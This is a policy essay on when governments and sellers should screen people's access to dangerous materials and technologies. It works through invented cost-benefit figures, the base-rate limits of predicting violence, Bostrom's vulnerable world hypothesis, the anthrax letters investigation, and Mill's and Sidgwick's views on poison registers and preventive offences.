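Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when the person who harmed them can't afford to. If a driver with few savings causes an expensive crash, the insurer can cover it up to the policy's limit. If the insurer can observe customers' precautions and charge less for them, customers also have a reason to take them. Otherwise, insurance may make people more careless, since someone else will pay. Insurers who turn away reckless customers are deciding who gets access, so a government that requires insurance partly hands the screening to private companies.

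A bond is money that an applicant deposits in advance and loses if they cause harm. It stops them from avoiding the penalty by hiding or spending their assets. But a bond big enough to cover mass harm would exclude almost every honest applicant, and one that ordinary people could afford would not deter somebody planning to kill thousands.

Both devices work much better for accidents than for attacks. Suppose one holder in a million will deliberately cause $30 million of damage. Charging every holder $30 would cover the average damage, but the attacker would also pay only $30. The fees could pay to rebuild a burnt building but couldn't compensate anyone who was killed.

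### A break-even rule

Where punishment and insurance are too weak, a screen may still cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose *N* people apply for access, of whom *M* are malicious and will each attempt one attack. An attempt succeeds with probability *a* and then does harm *H*, so without a screen the expected harm is *M·a·H*. The screen catches a share *s* of the malicious applicants, but a share *d* of those get the means elsewhere. On the other side, each check costs *c*, and the screen wrongly refuses a share *f* of the *N* − *M* harmless applicants, who each lose a benefit *b*. Screening pays when

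s·M·a·H·(1 − d) > N·c + f·(N − M)·b

The left side is the expected harm prevented, and the right side is the combined cost of the checks and wrongful refusals. The values in this table are invented.

| Input | Invented value | How anyone could find it out |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, applicants | 1,000,000 | Count them |
| *c*, cost of a check | $20 | Accounts, plus an allowance for applicants' time |
| *f*, share of harmless applicants refused | 1% | Partly from successful appeals |
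| *b*, benefit each of them loses | $500 | Prices and surveys, though a few people may lose far more |
| *M*, malicious applicants | 10 | Very hard, because past attackers are so few |
| *s*, share of them caught | 80% | Very hard, because people the screen stops never show what they would have done |
| *a*, chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | Hard, because attempts are rare and technology changes |
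| *d*, share who get the means elsewhere | 0 | Hard, because illegal suppliers keep no public records |

With these values, the checks cost $20 million and the wrongful refusals almost $5 million. The screen stops eight of the ten attackers, which prevents 0.8 of a successful attack on average. Dividing $25 million by 0.8 gives a break-even harm of about $31 million per successful attack. If half the attackers the screen stops can get the means elsewhere, the break-even harm doubles to about $62 million. For a government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, $31 million is equivalent to about three deaths. On these assumptions, the government should screen buyers of a weapon that typically kills ten people in a successful attack, but not buyers of one that typically kills one.

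An official might misjudge the cost of a check by a factor of two, but could easily be wrong about *M* or *a* by a factor of ten, and the errors multiply. If there is only one malicious applicant and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the break-even harm is about $3.1 billion, a hundred times higher. So two sensible people can accept the same rule and still disagree about whether to screen.

The rule can also help decide how strict a screen should be. Suppose a more thorough check costs $60 instead of $20, catches 90% of malicious applicants instead of 80%, and refuses 3% of harmless ones instead of 1%. If the stricter check costs an extra $50 million overall and prevents an extra 0.1 successful attacks on average, it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least $500 million of harm. If an attack would do less harm than that, the cheaper check may still be worthwhile because it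 stops most attackers.

*M* should include only people whom the threat of punishment has not deterred. If the threat of prison deters five of the ten, the break-even harm doubles, so good policing is a reason for lighter screening. The rule doesn't count people who never apply because of the check. Some of them are attackers, which makes the screen more valuable than it seems, but many more are probably harmless people who dislike paperwork. Because malice is so rare, nearly everyone the screen refuses is also harmless. In this example, it refuses about 10,000 harmless people and eight attackers.

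### Getting it from someone else

Even an accurate screen is useless if the people it refuses can easily get the capability elsewhere. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies. None of these attempts was completely effective, but they tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they had strong reasons to want it, or when many parties had a say.

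Nuclear weapons and encryption are close to opposite extremes. The general principles of the bomb did not stay secret, but a bomb-maker still needs materials and equipment that governments can restrict. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption through export controls and largely failed, because code is easy to copy and internet commerce was growing. So *d* is low for enriched uranium and close to 1 for an algorithm that is already in circulation.

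Honest people can find it harder than malicious people to replace a capability they are denied. Sandberg says bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers need funding and a good reputation, while criminals are already breaking the law. In his account, drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while illegal producers carried on and even found new methods. Screening can fail in the same way if honest applicants go without access while attackers find another supplier. If honest applicants could switch suppliers just as easily, they would lose little, and the screening would mostly be wasted paperwork.

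But a substitute is often worse than the original. Someone a legal seller turns away may pay more, wait longer, get a weaker product, or unknowingly deal with a police informant. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, so the existence of a black market alone doesn't justify setting *d* at 1.

The value of one seller's screening also depends on what other sellers do. If one seller screens and ten others don't, *d* might be 0.9, and the break-even harm would be about $312 million on the invented figures above. If all eleven screen and *d* falls to 0.1, the break-even harm would be about $35 million. A rule that binds every seller can therefore be worthwhile even if screening by any one of them alone would not be.

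Over long periods, *d* may approach 1 whatever gatekeepers do. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless they effectively stop developing science and technology. If the conjecture is right, screening can only delay access. Sandberg would use the delay to advance technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it, an approach called differential technology development. He imagines a history in which people had vaccines before long sea voyages began, and the New World avoided its massive pandemics. Similarly, keeping a pathogen's recipe from spreading for five years helps a lot if a vaccine arrives in the fourth year, but much less if nobody is working on one.

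### Rare malice among many holders

The break-even rule uses averages, but for the worst harms people may care more about whether a catastrophe happens at all. If each holder independently has a probability *p* of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one of *N* holders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same mathematics as in the ruin argument, with people in place of repeated exposures. If *p* is one in 10 million, again an invented figure, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 9.5% with a million holders. With a hundred million holders, each no more dangerous than before, it is above 99.99%.

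A screen that prevents most catastrophes can still be nearly useless if a single one could end civilisation. Suppose a hundred million people had a technology and would cause ten catastrophes a year on average. A screen that prevented 80% of these would leave two a year. That would be a great improvement if each one destroyed a city block, but the chance of at least one in a given year would still be 86%. To bring that chance down to about 1%, the screen would have to prevent 99.9% of them. Allowing only 100,000 people to have the technology would achieve the same thing, at the same rate of catastrophes per person, without any judgment of character. For the most extreme capabilities, it may therefore be more effective to ask how many people need access than to ask which of them are trustworthy.

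If the first million holders each pose a one in 10 million risk but the other 99 million each pose a tenth of that, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 66%. People may also imitate earlier attackers, in which case the risks are not independent. *p* is also hard to measure. Thirty years without a catastrophe among a million holders would be fairly good evidence that *p* is below one in 10 million, because if it were that high or higher, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long would be at most 5%. But few people would want to wait 30 years, and the result would be weak evidence about next year's technology.

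### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes this reasoning much further. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban physics research or confiscate all the glass, but the secret would leak, and some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

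Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing even crimes that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts for over a decade.

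A more destructive attack can leave the world vulnerable even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. In the break-even rule, *H* is so large for the pathogen that even a tiny number of malicious people would justify expensive screening.

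Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and screening individuals is relevant to only one, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. The others are a weapon that gives powerful states an incentive to strike first, an activity such as burning fuel in which many small harms add up to devastation, and an experiment with a danger that nobody foresaw. In these three cases, the people responsible would mostly have ordinary or even admirable motives, so checking for malice would not stop them.

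Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that general protection against discoveries that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be in place before the discovery.

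He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of a machine that anyone can buy. These ordinary screens could pass the break-even test even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, and having only a few providers would keep *d* low.

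Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In the passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he finds a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too heavily on governance is dangerous. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. But he adds that the harm depends on what defences exist and whether they arrive before the weapon. For example, a pathogen could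 be deadly to one population and harmless to another with immunity. The worst case is a recipe that no defence could stop. He says he relies partly on intuition, and suspects that training shapes such intuitions, which might explain why many economists are less worried than physicists and chemists.

The evidence is therefore thin, and the hypothesis is hard to test because it includes no date. It could still be right, but it is a weak basis for a policy with large and immediate downsides.

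The most serious of those drawbacks is that the people running the surveillance could themselves be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a discovery that would devastate civilisation, and that worldwide surveillance would stop nine in ten such disasters. That would lower the risk by nine percentage points, but the world would be no safer if surveillance also carried a 9% chance of creating an equally bad and lasting tyranny. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has reliable ones. Harsh surveillance might also drive more people to violence, and the watchers would have to learn about dangerous discoveries to look for them.

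Bostrom replies, in effect, that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He is probably right, but governments would have to decide whether to expand surveillance before they knew whether it was necessary. A laboratory that checks its own staff has far less power to abuse than an authority that watches everyone, so the risk of abuse is a reason to prefer narrow screening, especially where a few suppliers control something that every attacker needs.

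### Waiting for evidence

Arrow and Fisher's option value is a reason to refuse access until more is known. But Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) that the prospect of learning more does not always favour caution now. People who expect better information may keep their options open, but they may also accept more risk today because they expect to manage it better later. Which effect is stronger depends partly on their attitude to risk.

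Decisions about access to dangerous capabilities should also depend on what kind of information will become available. A trial with a few thousand users can show whether a technology works, how people use it and what it is worth to them, but it reveals very little about rare malicious users. If ten people in a million are malicious, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has a 90% chance of including none of them. A trial without attacks is therefore almost no evidence that wide release would be safe from attackers. Expert tests of how much damage a malicious user could do would usually be more informative.

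Waiting is also less valuable if someone else can release the technology anyway. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out whether it would. (Their actual calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this.) The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but feared that Germany might not. They might have decided that testing the bomb was less dangerous than letting Hitler have the only one.

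Screening can kill people by delaying access to something that would save them. Suppose a new medicine has a 90% chance of being safe and saving 5,000 lives a year, and a 10% chance of killing 20,000 people in its first year, after which doctors would notice and stop using it. A year-long trial would reveal which is true. Releasing the medicine immediately would save an average of 0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,500 lives during that year, so waiting would be a mistake even though the trial is perfectly accurate. If instead the medicine would kill 20,000 people a year for ten years before anyone could stop it, immediate release would lead to an average of 15,500 more deaths than waiting.

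Figueroa and colleagues cite the American ban on thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects elsewhere, as a precaution that prevented great harm. They also mention the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners, but evidence from other countries later showed that these cause little harm. Losing a sweetener unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience, but wrongly banning a medicine could be fatal for patients who need it.

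The average benefit *b* in the break-even rule can hide such cases. In the example, the screen wrongly refuses 10,000 people who lose $500 each, or $5 million in total. If one of them would have used a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine worth $1 billion, refusing that person costs 200 times the $5 million estimate. A gatekeeper who can identify such applicants should check them first and most carefully, because wrongly refusing them and wrongly approving them are both expensive.

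## Can people show in advance that they are trustworthy?

A gatekeeper can check who applicants are, whether they can handle something safely, what they have done before, what they want it for, and what sort of people they seem to be, but some of these checks are far more reliable than others. A driving test is good evidence of competence because a learner can't fake being able to park. A stated purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can claim to have peaceful plans, and people with violent plans have the most reason to sound convincing.

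### What a check can measure

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal to license the users of advanced AI systems, compares several existing licences. British driving examiners mostly test competence. Drivers must prove their identity and pass an eyesight test, a theory exam and a practical exam. Swiss police mostly look for signs of bad intent when someone applies for a firearm licence. Applicants must have a clean criminal record and a legitimate need, and show no sign of being a threat, but they don't need any safety training.

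Under the proposal, AI users would take an online course, pass a test and show identification. This might prevent careless mistakes, but the proposal is also meant to reduce malicious use, and a malicious person could pass the test too.

| What the gatekeeper checks | Usual evidence | How a dangerous applicant could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, proof of address | By giving their real name |
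| Competence | Exam, training | By being competent, which may make them more dangerous |
| Record | Search for convictions | By never having had one |
| Purpose | Proof of a trade, employer's letter | By having a real job that needs the material |
| Character | References, interview | By having behaved well so far |

### Ten people in a million

Bad intent is so rare that even a good test for it would mostly refuse harmless people. The screen in the break-even example catches 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Among a million applicants, ten of them attackers, it stops eight attackers and refuses about 10,000 harmless people. Someone it refuses is 80 times as likely to be dangerous as the average applicant, but the chance is still only about 1 in 1,250.

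Passing the screen doesn't prove much either, because nearly everyone who passes was harmless to begin with. Two of the 990,000 people who pass are malicious, or about one in 495,000, compared with one in 100,000 among all applicants.

For half of its refusals to be correct, the screen would have to refuse only eight harmless people instead of 10,000, while still catching eight attackers. Repeated testing could achieve this in theory. If everyone who failed took a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 100 harmless people and six attackers would fail both. About one harmless person and five attackers would also fail a third such test. But by then nearly half of the ten attackers would have passed one of the tests. Real tests are also rarely independent. For example, someone who shares a name with a criminal will probably fail every database search for the same reason.

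Employers who use lie detectors face the same choice. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, warned that security agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one threat, or else pay for an expensive investigation of everyone who tested positive. Investigating is usually fairer, since a 1 in 1,250 chance that an employee is a threat is hardly enough reason to end a career, though it may justify a closer look.

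### How well experts predict violence

The best-studied predictions of violence are about people who have already been in prison or a psychiatric hospital. Professionals assess them with structured instruments, which either calculate a probability from a set of risk factors or guide the professional's judgement of those factors. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nine common instruments from 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries. About 24% of them offended over an average of four years.

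The instruments designed to predict violence rated 92% of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they gave the same ratings to 64% of those who did not. In the median sample, 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk later became violent, compared with 9% of those rated low risk.

The figure of 41% depends heavily on how common violence was in these samples, where the median rate was 32%. If *b* is the share of people who are dangerous, *s* the share of them whom a test flags, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it flags, then

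share of flagged people who are dangerous = s·b ÷ (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the violence instruments and to the invented screen.

| Dangerous people in the population | Share of flagged people who are dangerous: violence instruments | Share of flagged people who are dangerous: invented screen |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 45% |
| 10 in a million | 0.0014% | 0.08% |

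If ten of a million applicants were attackers, the instruments for predicting violence would flag about 640,000 harmless people to find nine of the attackers. This is only an illustration, because the instruments were not designed for ordinary applicants and their error rates might differ for that group.

Newer reviews are no more encouraging. They mostly report the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients who had left secure hospitals. For violent reoffending, the pooled chance was between 64% and 72%, depending on the instrument. Nine of the studies reported the share of warnings that were correct, which ranged from 30% to 74%. All but one of the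 50 studies had a high risk of bias.

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found figures of 57% to 75% in large independent studies of tools that inform sentencing. Small studies, and those co-written by a tool's developers, typically overestimated how well the tools performed. Only two of the 36 studies compared the predicted number of reoffenders with the actual number, and in one of them a tool for assessing the risk of sexual offending predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer tool, OxRec, on 1,770 former prisoners and found a figure of 71%.

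In the 2012 review, Fazel and colleagues observed that these scores are about as good as those of well-known methods for predicting heart disease. But a mistaken warning about violence can keep someone locked up. The reviewers concluded that the instruments should not decide detention or release alone, and suggested using them to identify people at low risk. A gatekeeper could similarly approve low-risk applicants quickly and spend more time on the others. However, the instruments rated only 36% of the people who stayed non-violent as low risk, so most harmless applicants would still face the longer check.

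Predicting mass murder among ordinary applicants is even harder. A first-time buyer of a chemical may have no file at all, unlike prisoners and patients, whose files are long. There have also been far too few mass murders with germs or poisons to test a prediction tool on.

### The right to be presumed harmless

The moral objection to acting on predictions would remain even if they were more accurate. In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), Jean Floud and Warren Young wrote that citizens have a right to be "presumed free of harmful intentions". They were discussing whether courts could hold dangerous offenders longer than their crimes deserved. They would allow this only for people who had already caused or risked grave harm.

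In *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, Bottoms and Brownsword (1982) argued that the conditions for preventive detention would wrongly rule out quarantining a traveller who has a deadly infection but is blameless. They preferred a test based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, in which only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. In their view, an offender's certain loss of freedom outweighs the possibility that someone else will lose their safety. Restricting access is easier to justify under this test than detention is, because someone who can't buy a strong acid loses much less than a prisoner does, and the possible harm may be much greater.

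In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2013) bases the presumption of innocence on a modest trust that citizens owe one another. If he approached someone to ask for directions and they pulled out a weapon, he would feel insulted, because he had done nothing to justify their suspicion. Locking a door isn't insulting, since a lock hinders only people trying to get in. Airport security burdens innocent people, but he thinks it may be acceptable if it applies to every passenger and isn't too onerous. He is more troubled by checks that single out suspicious groups, and he doesn't think such checks can be justified just by showing that members of the group are more likely to be dangerous.

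A defender of licensing can reply that a licence is a condition of use, not an accusation. Every learner takes the driving test, so no learner has reason to feel insulted. Duff accepts licences for driving, practising medicine and owning guns because these activities endanger others, require skill and care, and are not essential to ordinary civic life. He hesitates about driving in places with poor public transport, where people without a licence are cut off from much of that life. The reply therefore fails for anything people need to live normally. By this standard, a government could hardly require a licence to use the telephone, even though criminals use telephones.

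It also becomes much weaker when officials judge an applicant's intentions. A driving examiner fails people for mistakes the examiner has seen, but an official who refuses someone because of a risk score singles that person out as untrustworthy. Duff draws a similar line on bail. He would let courts demand assurances from all defendants facing the same kind of charge, because the suspicion then comes with the role of defendant. He objects when a judge asks more of one defendant who seems especially likely to flee. A shall-issue licence with fixed conditions fits this reasoning better than a may-issue licence. Duff allows officials to refuse a gun licence on evidence that the applicant might misuse the gun, but the 10,000 harmless people whom the screen refuses may have done nothing to lose anyone's trust.

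Duff admits that this trust will sometimes be misplaced, and that citizens have to accept some risk of becoming victims. That is reasonable to ask when a mistake might lead to a burglary, but much less so when it might start an epidemic. He also accepts that courts may occasionally have to detain a dangerous defendant before trial, but says this detention infringes a right and that the courts owe the defendant compensation. A gatekeeper who refuses thousands of harmless people to stop eight attackers might similarly owe the harmless people something, such as a quick appeal.

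### Who gives up when they have to ask

Having to ask for permission may put off even people who would get it. In *Permissions in Governance*, the writer Sarah Constantin distinguishes the cost of a prohibition from the cost of compliance. The cost of a prohibition is what people lose by not doing what the rule forbids, plus any penalty for doing it. The cost of compliance is the effort of finding out what the rule allows and proving that one is obeying it, and it falls on everybody. If a government simplifies its environmental paperwork but keeps its pollution limits, developers save money without making the air dirtier. Rule-makers should make compliance easy unless they want people to compete for a limited number of places.

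Constantin argues that requiring people to ask permission discourages the wrong people. Considerate people don't like to bother anyone, so they ask too rarely, while pushy people keep asking. Some patients with chronic pain go without medication because they dread being suspected of drug-seeking by a doctor. Toyota lets any worker stop the production line, because workers who had to ask a superior first would let defects and dangers pass.

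Suppose 10 in a million potential applicants are attackers, and having to ask for access deters 30% of harmless applicants but only 10% of malicious ones. Nine attackers would remain among about 700,000 applicants, or 13 per million. There would be one fewer attacker, but each applicant would be slightly more likely to be one.

These percentages are invented, and Constantin gives examples instead of measurements. A poisoner also may not behave like a pushy colleague, because making a request attracts attention that criminals want to avoid. But a seller who keeps records might deter criminals even if the staff are friendly, so this doesn't justify making the process unpleasant.

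She recommends impersonal boundaries, such as locks, passwords and cards with a fixed spending limit. A shy person can try a password without fearing a disappointed look, and bullying can't raise a card's spending limit. When a human has to decide, emails and standard forms can have some of the same effect. For dangerous goods, the equivalent might be a published concentration limit or a fixed list of licence conditions. However, attackers can study a fixed rule, and it can't pick out a strange request that nobody foresaw when writing it. A commenter on the post similarly said that most ways of making compliance easier also create opportunities to evade the rule.

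Constantin also describes "do-ocracy", a practice in some shared workshops where people act without asking and the group discusses it only if someone objects. This saves time because nobody minds most of what people do. But she concedes that it works badly for "very severe, irreversible risks", because the group can respond only after the harm is done. Groups that face such risks develop permission rules, like those that insurers impose. She also thinks people have more reason to want to be asked first when they fear new kinds of trouble that they can't describe in advance. So her argument supports impersonal rules that are easy to apply for most things, but it is compatible with requiring permission to work with a deadly pathogen.

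### The trusted insider

People who work with deadly pathogens have usually shown that they are qualified and have a good reason to do the work. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's institute for research on infectious diseases, who had created and maintained the batch the spores came from. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

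If the Department is right, the attacker was an expert with a good reason to handle anthrax, and no test of identity, competence or purpose would have stopped him. Investigators later collected emails that they took as evidence that his mental health was worsening before the attacks. They also found signs that his life's work seemed about to fail and that he often used false names. But many scientists with mental health problems or failing projects never hurt anyone, so screening for such signs would mostly exclude harmless people and might discourage staff from seeking treatment.

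Apparent warning signs can mislead, as they did when investigators suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill. He had worked at the same institute, had access to the same strain of anthrax, seemed to know how an attack by post would work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax. But biodefence experts often devised attack scenarios for training, and he had a persistent infection that the antibiotic could treat. By August 2002 it was widely known that he was under investigation. The Department eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch.

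The case against Ivins remains disputed. In February 2011, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that their link to Ivins's flask was weaker than the US Department of Justice had stated. The FBI and the Department issued a response, which is included in the Department's *Amerithrax Documents*. The FBI maintained that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, not only the science. If Ivins was innocent, seven years of investigation led to the wrong man, and nobody knows what checks the real sender had passed.

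### Tracing instead of predicting

The same investigation suggests that checks can be useful even if they can't predict who is dangerous, because they make users traceable. Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. Once they had concluded that the spores came from a single batch, they could concentrate on the few people who had been allowed access to it, although nobody had predicted which of them would attack.

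In Shavell's model, traceability raises the chance that the person responsible will face a penalty, so it can deter people whom no screen would catch. Suppose a register of buyers leads four of the ten malicious applicants to give up. The register stops half as many attackers as the screen that catches eight, but it doesn't turn away any of the 10,000 harmless people. It also fits Duff's presumption more easily, because everyone gives their name and no official has to guess anyone's intentions.

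The European Commission has a poor opinion of sales records for explosives precursors, so it is uncertain how many attackers would give up. Tracing also works much better for rare materials than for common ones, because a list of everyone who bought a common chemical may contain thousands of names.

The anthrax investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work, even though the material was rare. If Ivins was the sender, traceability didn't deter him, although he must have known that few people had access to his flask. He may not have expected anyone to trace the anthrax to it, because scientists developed the necessary genetic tests only after the attacks. A register therefore deters people more if they know that investigators can already match the material to its source.

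## What does control of tools and materials cost the innocent?

Mill's sales records for poisons were also meant to trace buyers instead of judging them, long before there were genetic tests for anthrax. They are a mild form of *indirect control*, which limits tools, materials or information that could serve a harmful act instead of forbidding the act itself. A law against murder places almost no burden on harmless people, because they don't want to murder anyone, but a restriction on arsenic makes it harder for them to get it when they need to kill rats.

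### Mill's poison register

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. Poisons are hard to fit under this principle because buying one harms nobody, though it may be the first step towards a murder. Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime, and that anyone may stop a person who is obviously preparing to commit one. But he thought the power to prevent crimes was far easier to abuse than the power to punish them. Almost everything people are free to do makes some crime easier, so officials can often justify extending this power by pointing to a real risk. For example, cars help robbers escape, and curtains hide what burglars are doing.

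Mill would have banned poisons if people used them only for murder. But people also wanted them for useful purposes, and any restriction that hindered murderers would hinder everyone else too. He therefore objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would always make the poison more expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get. He thought this infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's.

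Mill proposed two milder measures. The first was a warning label, which takes away nobody's liberty because no buyer could wish not to know that a product is poisonous. The second was a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, what they bought and how much, and their stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill called such records "preappointed evidence", Jeremy Bentham's term for evidence that the law has people create before there is any dispute. Signatures on a contract, for example, take honest people a moment but make it much harder to pass off a false contract as a real one.

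Mill thought a register of poison sales would burden crime more than liberty because every buyer gives the same details at the sale, but those details can later be used against a murderer. A farmer with rats can buy arsenic by giving his name and stating his purpose. A murderer can do the same, but if someone in his house dies, the police can find out when he bought the arsenic, how much he bought and what he said it was for. The seller has to record the purpose but doesn't have to believe it, so access stays open by default and an honest buyer with an unusual reason doesn't have to persuade anyone.

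This works only if the criminal hopes to get away with it, as many poisoners did, since they wanted doctors to mistake the murder for an illness. Mill also doesn't discuss in this passage what else people might do with a book of names, addresses and purposes.

He did allow stricter controls on people who had already shown that they were dangerous. He thought drunkenness was not normally the law's business, but he would let the law penalise someone for getting drunk again after a conviction for drunken violence. This would reverse the default only for the person convicted.

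### When a milder rule is enough

In *The Elements of Politics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick was more willing than Mill to weigh such controls case by case. He called them "indirectly individualistic" because they aim only to protect individuals from harm by others, but do so by forbidding acts that may do no harm. His examples include limits on making and transporting explosives, and on importing cattle from countries where disease is common. Any given cargo might be harmless, but he thought most prudent people could see that the risk was too great.

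He thought some of these burdens were so light that nobody would hesitate to impose them if they worked at all. They included labelling poisons, recording who bought them, and requiring printers to put their names on publications. For heavier burdens, he wanted lawmakers to weigh the annoyance and expense, including any loss from making an industry replace a cheap process with a costlier one, against the harm that experience showed the rule could prevent. He did not believe that anyone could state a general limit, but he held that "a milder degree of interference, if effective, is generally to be preferred".

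Sidgwick's rule depends on the condition "if effective." A register is milder than a ban, but if it stops no poisoners, the rule gives no reason to choose it. The rule is also harder to apply to new technologies, because nobody has experience of what controls on them would prevent.

Sidgwick also noticed that it matters whom a rule restrains. A law might punish drunkenness only in public, or it might forbid publicans to serve customers who are clearly drunk. He considered the second rule just as intense as the one it replaces, but less vexatious because it applies to fewer people. However, a shopkeeper can't recognize a poisoner the way a publican can recognize a drunk customer, so a rule that is formally about sellers may still burden every buyer.

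### Crimes that hurt nobody

A government can also punish people for having dangerous tools or materials. Legal theorists call such crimes preventive offences. They include carrying a weapon, possessing explosives and preparing for an attack, none of which hurts anyone in itself.

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the American philosopher of law Douglas Husak sets four conditions for making it a crime to possess something that could lead to harm. The offence must address a substantial risk of serious harm, and punishing it must make that harm less likely. The state must also be entitled to forbid people from causing that harm directly. If it may not punish people for harming their own health, it may not punish them for owning things that could lead them to do so. Finally, the offender must be blameworthy in relation to the eventual harm, not just for breaking a rule about objects.

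The British legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner reach similar conclusions in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state's duty to protect people can justify some offences that apply before anyone gets hurt. But they want the law to treat people as responsible agents, who may still change their minds. They argue that the earlier the law intervenes, the more it should require proof of a guilty state of mind, and that the state should not use a coercive measure when a less restrictive one would do.

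Section 58 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000, a hard case for both theories, makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, which since 2019 has expressly included journalism and academic research. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. One defendant in that case was a prisoner with schizophrenia who had collected information about explosives to annoy the prison staff. The judges held that his motive was not a reasonable excuse.

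The offence clearly meets one of Husak's conditions, because the state may prohibit bombings. It is less clear that it meets his two conditions about risk. The harm is grave, but few people who read about explosives will ever use them, and a determined attacker may find the same information in another country or memorise it. The offence fails the condition about blame, because it covers people who intend no harm. It fails Ashworth and Zedner's test for much the same reason.

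Parliament created a narrower offence in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which punishes preparation for terrorism only if the person intends to commit terrorist acts or help someone else do so. That requirement protects the prisoner who was annoying the guards. But prosecutors then have to prove what someone was planning, perhaps before the person has done much about it, so some real plotters will probably go free and endanger the public. The broader offence reduces that danger by accepting a greater risk that harmless readers will be convicted.

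### What harmless people lose

**Innocent people lose legitimate uses.** People who fly model aircraft often use fuel containing nitromethane, which the European Union restricts as an explosives precursor. They may switch to a weaker fuel or give up the hobby. Such losses are usually small and therefore easy to ignore, but they affect far more people than would ever make a bomb. Higher prices have a similar effect. Mill, writing about taxes on alcohol, pointed out that every increase in cost is a prohibition for those who can't afford the new price.

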